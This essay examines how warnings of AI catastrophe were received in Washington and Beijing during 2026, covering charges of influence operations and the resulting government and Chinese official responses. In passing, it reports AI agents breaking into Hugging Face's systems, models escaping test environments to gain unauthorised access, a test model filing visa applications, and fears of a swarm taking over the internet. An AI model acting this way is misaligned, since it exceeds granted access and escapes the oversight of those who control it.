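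Six House Republicans went further on 21 July and asked the Justice Department to examine whether any organisation engaged in public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as a foreign agent. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), also cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

Their evidence was mostly indirect. The House committee pointed to funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. Overlapping messages are weak evidence when both sides are repeating the news, and WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes that American outlets had published many stories on the same subjects as the Chinese ones. The funding evidence is better, but it combines different kinds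 of donors. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report listed foreign billionaires separately from Chinese state media and from American groups with alleged Chinese backing, so Cotton's $2 billion is not a measure of Chinese money. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, found that the institute offered little direct evidence of a campaign. Several of the groups the institute named denied receiving Chinese funding.

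### Who opposes data centres

In March 2026 a Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre where they live. Roth, a media critic, notes that 63 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats were opposed, and that only 53 per cent of Americans would have opposed a nuclear power plant. A University of Pennsylvania survey found that opposition rose by 12 percentage points between late winter and August. A few hundred accounts without an audience are very unlikely to have caused that rise, though someone who believes in a foreign campaign might cite it as evidence.

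Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had been following the debate for about a year when WIRED asked it for evidence of foreign operations. Its analyst Dina Sadek said it had generally found none, with two exceptions: a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may only have been trying to make money. She said Americans were leading the conversation. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, similarly said of the operation his team had exposed that "the debate existed already."

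A dispute in Utah shows how badly accusations of Chinese influence can go wrong when they target specific groups. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, wanted to build a data centre there roughly twice the size of Manhattan. When residents objected, he said his staff had found "two cells" working for the Chinese government: a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a small political consultancy. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed to have evidence of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later cut the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

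O'Leary had a financial interest in his accusation, and so did others who made it. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes AI industry groups making the same accusation in early June, when local opposition was threatening their building plans. Anyone who discounts an AI company's warning because the company might profit from it has the same reason to discount these accusations.

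Independent researchers used to help determine whether an adversary wrote a message or only repeated it. DiResta describes how the government dismantled the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda, political pressure closed the Stanford group she worked for, and platforms stopped sharing data about the networks they removed. The intelligence agencies' own centre on foreign influence shrank in 2025. Officials now have to rely more on companies such as OpenAI and X, which both have a stake in the answer.

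### From electricity bills to extinction

Cotton's letter also connects data centres with warnings of AI catastrophe. He complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI" at which two of the four speakers were "Chinese government affiliates". Owen identifies them as Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, and questions whether their call for restraint is sincere when Beijing is pressing ahead with its own AI.

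Owen's doubt is a version of the deception hypothesis, although both men spoke openly as Chinese scholars. It has some basis, since a Chinese academic with official ties can't easily contradict his government while in Washington. But people in any country can disagree with its industrial policy, and in 2023 Zeng had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. More importantly, American researchers had been making the same argument for years, and doubts about the two scholars don't weaken the American evidence.

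Roth feared that people would make this jump. He pointed out that Alethea had studied only data centres and had offered no evidence that foreign campaigns were behind criticism of AI in general. He wrote that industry and government could still use its findings to discredit that criticism, and that critics might censor themselves for fear of being called foreign agents.

### The September dispute

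In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies paused some of their tests.

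On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed about the danger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best.

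Coxon's resignation is a fairly good example of a costly signal. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He did keep shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing the company of recklessness would be an odd way to promote them, even if frightening talk about AI makes every AI company look more valuable. His sacrifice is evidence that he believed what he wrote, though weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was worried about what it would do later. His claim about what his colleagues believed was the one outsiders could best check, and some colleagues confirmed it in public.

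#### Charges of a domestic plot

Critics called the resignation a publicity operation within days. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the evidence of one critic, the researcher Parker Thayer. Thayer found that people who warn about AI extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes and belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Two of the main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon had come forward so close to the release of a radical AI bill, and thought this was the start of a well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion".

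Thayer's facts about the funding may well be right, but they are weak evidence of who planned the posts. People who already feared AI would have been the first to share Coxon's message even if nobody had asked them to. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because the industry would otherwise have used one to improve its own image. That is a good argument against the idea that money produced the whole reaction, but someone may still have helped with the launch.

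Elon Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been under way for a long time. Both alleged hidden authorship, but neither named a foreign government in these remarks. Other prominent Americans did accuse China of backing calls for AI safety, as Siegel's article on the psy-op accusations records.

#### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. Citing the Hugging Face attack, he worried that such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that development should slow and asked for the government's help with international coordination. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports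 that Musk also responded favourably. In less than a week, Musk had called the alarm a psy-op and welcomed a proposal based on the same fears. He may have thought that people were exploiting a real danger, which would make his two responses consistent but would be no reason to ignore the danger.

Amodei is an unlikely agent of Beijing, since he claims in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises the essay for making this claim without enough argument, and Chinese state media read the essay as a plan to hold China back.

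Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until earlier that year, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. This was a reasonable test of their sincerity, since an executive who really fears a technology can stop building it. But a company that stops alone loses its customers to rivals that carry on, and the danger remains. Amodei had written that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and someone who believes that would want rules that bind everyone. The companies' failure to stop on their own is therefore only weak evidence that they are bluffing.

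Sacks had made a more specific charge in 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Regulatory capture is when companies get control of the rules meant to restrain them. Sacks repeated the phrase in November 2026 about a more detailed plan from Amodei. This charge of commercial motive has some support. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Karpf wants strong regulation and objects to letting the industry write it. So people can fully accept the charge of motive and still take the warning seriously.

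President Trump went much further on 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports a post in which he said it was a "HOAX" that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity. He also wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. He named no conspirators and did not say that China had written anything. Reagan had been more specific about the nuclear freeze movement, saying foreign agents had helped create it.

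In another post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticize their business sense, but his point conflicts with Sacks's theory. If strict rules would bankrupt the AI companies, their leaders aren't asking for them out of commercial self-interest, and the request is evidence that they are sincere. Trump is wrong about the bankruptcy if the rules would instead protect the companies from competition. The two men could be thinking of different rules, but an official can't consistently use both arguments against the same proposal.

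| Who | Remark | Kind of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton, June | A Chinese-led network is manipulating opinion on data centres | Authorship and amplification |
| Owen, September | Chinese scholars who urge restraint may not be sincere | Deception by an openly foreign source |
| Thayer, September | Coxon's posts began an operation to help Democrats | Authorship, by Americans |
| Musk, September | Someone had long prepared the ground for a "psy op" | Authorship, with no state named |
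| Sacks, September | The companies don't need permission to slow down | Insincerity, probably with a commercial motive |
| Sacks, 2025 and November 2026 | Anthropic wants regulatory capture | Commercial motive |
| Trump, September | AI doom is a hoax, and only China is happy about the conspiracy | Benefit, with unnamed conspirators |

Some of the reaction may itself have been organised. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, though Johnston found none for several. His method has the same weakness as Thayer's. People who dislike AI regulation would have posted more after a viral resignation with or without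 coordination. And since Johnston picked accounts that were promoting the attacks, his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry.

### What the government did

The government had already started to act on the dangers of advanced AI. In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) adds that officials could have access up to 30 days before a model's release. Soon afterwards, Sacks argued against going further. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he says that an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could erase the United States' lead over China,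 which he puts at only six to nine months. His argument is about who would benefit from regulation, and it doesn't depend on accusing anyone of deceit.

On 12 June, two days after Cotton's letter, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let the company restore them on 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so the action fits a fear of misuse or theft better than a fear of models escaping human control. But the department clearly thought that an AI model could be dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it.

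In a separate dispute, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by trying to label the company a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to deal with sabotage by adversaries. Formally, this was the closest any agency came to treating a company that warns about AI as an enemy's instrument. But the dispute was about the terms of military use, and officials could pursue it without any view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The Pentagon also joined the September dispute, posting from one of its accounts that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted the statement. Effective altruism is a charitable movement that funds much AI safety work.

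Two weeks after Trump's hoax post, the administration publicly changed its approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the 29 September announcement, where the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Several chief executives signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the President announced the task force on 4 October.

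Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter that gives them 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. They also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering three areas:

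- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last of these comes closest to the fear that people could lose control of an AI system. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

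The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, so the Force will finish its work under a Democratic Congress that can hold hearings on it and demand documents. The Force answers to the President, so the election doesn't change who runs it. Outsiders may learn little before then. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the June arrangement.

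### Whether officials dismissed the warnings

No public record shows an American security agency rejecting a warning of AI catastrophe because it believed a foreign state had written it. This is only modestly reassuring, because evidence of such a rejection would probably be classified. The administration's public actions are more informative. It put its intelligence chief in charge of studying AI dangers and demanded that companies report more of them, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the dangers were entirely an enemy invention.

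Trump signed the June order and created the Force himself, so the main gap is between what his administration said and what it did, not between the president and his agencies. Putin's words and his security services' actions seem to have diverged in the same way before the Crocus City Hall attack. In such cases, the dismissive words can end up changing the actions. An analyst who has read the President's posts may decide that a report on loss of control will not help a career, even if no one has alleged foreign influence.

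If the science advisers who write the Force's report are the council that Sacks and Kratsios lead, then Sacks, one of the most prominent critics of AI warnings, will help assess those warnings. He could do that fairly, and a sceptic may ask useful questions. But he would also help decide what the report leaves out, which was Grabo's concern about summaries.

The government has so far refused to regulate AI. Amodei wanted rules, and the Force started without any. This counts as dismissal only if officials would have accepted the same proposal from someone they trusted. They probably would not have, since the administration already opposed AI regulation before September for reasons of growth and competition with China. Churchill likewise rejected Bohr's argument when his own ministers made it. Suspicion about motives made the refusal easier to defend, but nothing in the record shows that it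 caused the refusal.

The charge of foreign influence had more visible effects in Congress, where it led to letters and requests for investigations aimed mainly at opponents of data centres. The July request about foreign-agent registration is broad enough to cover groups that campaign about AI catastrophe, and the Justice Department using it against them would be a serious change.

### Whether the incidents persuaded officials

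Perhaps officials became more serious about AI because of what the models did, and the arguments of people like Coxon made little difference. Hugging Face was an outside company with its own computers, so an official could believe the attack had happened without trusting anyone's predictions. The Force's work fits this explanation well, since its reporting system deals with breaches and hacks, and its first case was something a model had done.

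The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the June order or the Commerce Department's action, which both came before it, and Trump still called AI doom a hoax about two months after it. The accord and the Force came only three to four weeks after Coxon's resignation. The main change in that time was in public attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which concern about AI grew more in one week than in the past year, and Ough counts dozens of members of Congress calling for action. The midterm elections were five weeks away when the executives signed the accord.

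The incidents may have influenced politicians by changing public opinion. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, names the Hugging Face attack as the most notable event leading up to September, and according to Obsolete, Coxon's message got wide attention because of news about the attack. Coxon himself cited that summer's incidents as signs of the danger. Consistent with this, the attack made catastrophe seem more plausible to participants in focus groups that Engagious ran in August. There is no way to test what would have happened without the attack, but most likely the incidents made Coxon's warning believable, his warning heightened fear of them, and the approaching election gave politicians a reason to respond quickly.

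The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could break into a real company's systems, but it was much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, and thinks an attack like this was 90 per cent likely if the danger is real and 50 per cent likely if AI is merely an ordinary, error-prone technology. The attack should raise the official's estimate only to 8.7 per cent. An administration could therefore consistently demand reports of every hack while dismissing AI catastrophe as a hoax, as this one more or less did. The people who warned of catastrophe had said that small failures would come first, but an official who acts only on failures that have already happened will not prepare for a large one that comes without smaller ones before it.

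## How AI warnings have been received in Beijing

In the week that President Trump said only China was happy about the campaign against AI, Chinese state media called Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown a strategy to contain China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported both reactions. The two sides may have judged the slowdown by different measures. Trump objected to regulation that he thought would ruin American companies, while the Chinese writers expected barriers aimed at China. If both meant the race between the two countries, they can't both have been right, because a slowdown can't put each country further behind the other.

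Chinese regulators and Communist Party writers have also warned that AI could escape human control, so China, like the United States, has produced both accusations and concern.

### Three replies to American companies

Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long commentary on Anthropic on 30 August, nine days before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. It contrasted Amodei's hopes for a world without poverty and his company's preparations for a record share sale with growing American opposition to Anthropic and doubts about monopoly by the technology giants. It also mentioned that China's industry ministry had accused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, of sending data about users to remote servers without their consent. According to Siegel, the account argued that American efforts to rein in other countries' "dangerous capabilities"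 would not look sincere until American companies faced real scrutiny at home.

The *Global Times* article appeared within days of Amodei's 12 September essay and alleged that a "silent AI Cold War" lay behind the essay. Asked about Amodei's concerns on 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering". This amounts to accusing Amodei of exaggerating, a milder charge than serving a secret American plan.

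Chinese media had been much less suspicious of the warnings themselves. On 10 September the *Global Times* reported plainly that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). The same day Guancha, a nationalist news site, ran *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm", 2026), an earnest summary of an essay by Jakub Pachocki. Guancha told readers that people may well be losing their understanding and control of AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes an equally faithful summary of an earlier Amodei essay, which an influential WeChat account posted in January.

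The danger did not change between 10 and 12 September, but Amodei proposed a policy to address it. The *Global Times* seems to have distrusted that policy far more than the warning itself.

### The Chinese case at its strongest

Anthropic had given Chinese officials good reason to doubt its intentions. On 14 May, while Trump was visiting China, the company published a paper on competition between the United States and China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes the future the company hoped for, in which the United States closes loopholes in its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. When Amodei proposed a slowdown four months later, Chinese officials already knew he wanted China to stay behind, and even a slowdown that bound both countries equally could preserve the American lead.

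Some American specialists also disliked the May paper. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology, criticised seven of its assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. One was that the next two years would settle the competition.

Export controls are the longest-running evidence for the Chinese view. According to a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, American officials mostly restricted particular companies and transactions in Trump's first term, and the Biden administration turned these restrictions into standing arrangements. A Chinese official who has watched several security arguments lead to new restrictions could reasonably expect the next one to do so too.

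Researchers at the Fudan centre also see a commercial motive in Amodei's warnings. They think he describes catastrophic risks to create urgency about regulation, then presents Anthropic's early compliance to investors as an advantage. They regard the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as branding that helps to hide its close ties with the military. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in offensive cyber missions.

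Finally, the United States had no binding national rules of the kind its executives were asking for. The June framework was voluntary, and Trump called September's accord only "morally binding". To Beijing, it could look as though Americans wanted the whole world to be careful while their own companies did as they liked.

This is a strong case about motives, and it justifies examining whom any American proposal would restrain, but it is weaker evidence of a coordinated plan. Amodei was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic, and earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had tried to label his company a supply chain risk. The suspicion also predates the warnings it was supposed to explain. In March 2025, the Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* was already accusing the United States of malicious interference in other countries' technology.

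The case also doesn't show that AI is safe. Chinese officials could reject every American proposal and still have their own models tested. One of those models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a testing environment in August.

Some Chinese scepticism does not stem from suspicion of American motives. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that China's developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks". Thorbecke (2026), who quotes him in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks that speeding up is the wrong answer. Others trust the state to cope. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a hypothetical official response to a rogue system, in which the state would pull the plug, black out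 the internet and arrest those responsible. That response may fail if the system has already copied itself abroad.

### What Chinese authorities have written about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before the dispute of 2026. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea through official documents. In September 2024, a safety framework prepared under the country's internet regulator said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and could end up competing with humans for control. A second version, a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that one of the new principles was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

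In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. A third version of the framework followed in September. Thorbecke notes that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether the trend could exceed human control.

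Writers for the Party also treated an American accident as proof of the danger. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website of the Party journal *Qiushi* ran a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026). Zhong wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, and blamed America's market-led approach for insufficient attention to safety. The commentary suited Chinese propaganda, but its criticism of the United States depends on the danger being real, so Zhong could not have made it while dismissing the whole subject as American fearmongering.

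The strongest statement appeared in the printed journal on 16 November. Qing Yuan (青原), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance", 2026), wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

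This is one sentence in a long essay that also discusses faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the small share of AI investment that reaches poor countries. Qing attacks "individual countries" for repeated export controls and for treating everything about AI as a security matter. Qing recommends keeping AI under human control and drawing firm safety limits, but doesn't call for a slowdown. Qing proposes that countries first build trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Someone who thought human survival was in immediate danger would probably not start with such work, although Qing argues that hostility between rival blocs rules out a broad agreement for now.

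*Qiushi*'s editors evidently stood by the sentence, since their website republished the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What real challenges face global AI governance", 2026), a shorter article made up of the essay's section on dangers.

In August a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up that legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Such standards could cover many ordinary faults, so the announcement is better evidence of concern about safety in general than of concern about extinction.

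### How much authority each text carries

| Text | Who is behind it | What it tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Yuyuan Tantian commentary, 30 August | A social media account linked to state television | A line that state media may promote, but not a policy |
| *Global Times* article, September | A state-owned newspaper, often harsher than official policy | As above |
| "Fearmongering" reply, 14 September | A Foreign Ministry spokesperson | The government's public answer to one question |
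| Safety frameworks, 2024–26 | Bodies working under the internet regulator | What regulators want developers to plan for; guidance, not law |
| Xi's speech, July | The leader of the Party and the state | The general line that other officials must follow |
| Qing Yuan's essay, 16 November | The Party's main theory journal; the author gives no office | A view that the Party allows in an authoritative place |
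| Planning agency's announcement, 3 November | A powerful government agency | A commitment to write rules, which do not yet exist |

The Foreign Ministry's reply is the only one of the three attacks that is a formal government statement. It came from officials who handle relations with the United States, not from those who assess AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the ministry's department for North America also led the Chinese side in the first official talks on AI, in 2024. The paper argues that both governments still lack an institution with the technical skill and authority to handle frontier models.

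The reply and the *Qiushi* essay are compatible. An official can believe that AI might threaten human survival and also that an American executive is exaggerating how soon that could happen. The internet regulator's website had already published a commentary making the point about survival, so the essay is new mainly because it appeared in a prestigious journal.

### How Americans read the *Qiushi* essay

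Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his judgement along with two doubts. Readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The second doubt matters less because the essay's words about human survival are clear either way.

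American officials appear to have said nothing in public about the essay, and no prominent American seems to have called it a ploy. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. This suggests that he saw some shared interest, but nothing links his remark to the essay, which was published four days earlier. The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

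The essay is poor evidence that Beijing wants to frighten the United States into slowing down, though a suspicious American analyst could still argue this. Owen had raised similar doubts about the two Chinese scholars at Senator Sanders's panel. But the essay appeared in Chinese, in a journal written mainly for Party officials, and contains no call to slow down. It also repeats a concern that Chinese regulators had published two years earlier. The third safety framework would be better evidence, since it also appeared in English and Thorbecke thinks it was clearly meant for Western readers.

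The analyst would have better reason to doubt the recommendations. Qing praises a new AI organisation based in Shanghai and condemns export controls, and China would gain if other governments agreed on either point. But American officials who rejected the warning for this reason would be making the same mistake as a Chinese official who rejects Amodei's warning because Amodei supports export controls.

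Readers who want cooperation can make the opposite mistake. In July the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collected Chinese leaders' remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The remarks are genuine and include an appeal to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". But a general promise to keep AI under control is not an agreement to stop building it, and the institute has reason to read such promises generously because it needs China's agreement for a halt.

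### Two divided debates that look united from abroad

According to Siegel, Sheehan has observed that each country's leaders may know their own debate mixes conflicting views, yet tend to see a grand conspiracy in the other's. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this habit in 1976, arguing that governments commonly see one another's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is.

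The *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as part of the strategy of an American "tech right", although Sacks and Trump, the most obvious members of any such group, were attacking the proposal. Americans who treat Chinese statements as a single campaign overlook similar disagreements in China. Huawei's chairman suggested that China might need to go faster on AI. The state-owned *China Daily* printed the opposite view, with a note that the opinions were not necessarily its own, in *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, an interview that the Macau Post Daily reprinted.

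People engage in mirror-imaging when they try to explain a rival's actions, though seeing the rival as more united than oneself is the reverse. In China, a large company would rarely contradict the government on national strategy, so a Chinese commentator may assume that Anthropic speaks for Washington. Americans often assume that China's leaders want to win the same race to superhuman AI that American companies talk about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that this misrepresents China's priorities.

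Sheehan explains in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) that Xi sees AI mainly as a tool for improving a huge range of industries, while Americans judge each new development by whether it brings human-level AI closer. The article also quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks each country bases its picture of the future on what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and imagine software rapidly improving itself. Chinese researchers have fewer chips and a strong robotics industry, and expect intelligence to grow through contact with the physical world. A Chinese official who shares that expectation may find a warning about an intelligence explosion implausible, and then look for a hidden reason Americans keep giving it.

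These national attitudes could change. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson also interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take human-level and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. If he is right, Chinese officials may soon hear similar warnings from their own engineers.

### What China's lack of pause groups shows

In September David Sacks pointed out that China has no "doomer" groups pushing for a pause in AI development. By Siegel's account, Sacks treated this as a primary sign that the American campaign was manufactured. He seems to have reasoned that a real danger would frighten people everywhere, so a movement found only in the United States must have some other cause.

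China would have almost no such groups even if its people were very worried. Chinese organisations generally have to register with the authorities, often with an official sponsor, and the police supervise foreign ones. In 2015 the police detained five women who were planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. A group that publicly demanded a halt to one of Xi's favoured technologies could expect at least as much trouble. China also has no independent trade unions, but nobody concludes from this that employers or foreign agents invented American workers' complaints.

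The absence of independent pause groups in China is weak evidence that its experts are unconcerned about AI. Suppose the chance of there being no such groups is 99 per cent if experts are unconcerned and 97 per cent if they are alarmed. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of alarm only from 50 per cent to about 49.5. The absence of such groups would be much stronger evidence in Britain or Canada, where people who fear AI are free to organise.

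Chinese experts do discuss AI safety where the state allows it, which weakens Sacks's argument. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how leading specialists organised themselves in a national association. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), published in August by a Tsinghua University scholar, discusses 19 unauthorised actions that British government testers recorded in agents running on American models. Dong used the tests to argue for better evidence and did not suggest that they were a Western trick.

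Chinese experts who work this way will probably ask for safeguards more often than for a pause, so their silence about a pause is only weak evidence that they think it is unnecessary. Sacks could also argue that a pause movement confined to the United States would help China, which may well be true if the movement succeeds. But that would not show that China created the movement.

### What the security services think

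The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, is the closest Chinese equivalent of the officials who would vet a suspect warning in Washington. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published a signed article on the dangers of AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* ("Minister of State Security: AI brings six major risks", 2026), on the financial site JRJ, summarises his list:

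- hostile forces spreading rumours and waging "cognitive warfare" against the Party
- automated cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- technological monopoly, which some countries defend in the name of national security
- disruption of social order and regulation
- changes in warfare

None of the six headings covers loss of human control. The first concerns people using AI against the Party, and most of the others also involve a rival or an enemy. This fits security officers' tendency to look for hostile intent, but Chen may have left accidents to the internet regulator because his ministry's job is to deal with spies and enemies. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing AI risks.

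Outsiders can't tell whether the ministry's analysts privately regard American warnings as an influence operation, or whether any of them has argued that the danger is real and been dismissed on those grounds. Chinese journalists can't investigate the ministry, and its files are unlikely to open soon. Even American intelligence agencies could not be sure how Soviet leaders saw the world in 1984, and an outsider reading public articles by Chinese officials has much less evidence than they had.

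Chen's article named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was transforming cyberattacks, and described a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. He evidently accepts that these companies' models are very powerful, even though state media distrust what the companies propose to do about them. His ministry may have reached that view from its own tests, from stolen information or from what the companies published. Knowing which would reveal a great deal about how the ministry treats a suspect source.

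## Changes inside agencies meant to get warnings heard

No American or Chinese agency is known to have published rules for handling an AI warning that may come from a rival. But intelligence services have been changing their procedures for half a century after officers ignored or disbelieved accurate information. The clearest test is Israel, which created a unit to challenge its own intelligence estimates after the surprise attack of 1973 and still had that unit when Hamas attacked in 2023.

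### Israel's official dissenters

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence did not expect Egypt to attack while its air force was so weak, or Syria to attack without Egypt, so officers interpreted the military buildup on both fronts as exercises and defensive moves. At the start of October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the southern command, wrote two papers arguing that the Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Eli Zeira, who had led military intelligence, alleged that Israel's best Egyptian source was a double agent, but he did so long after the war, so the allegation does little to explain the surprise.

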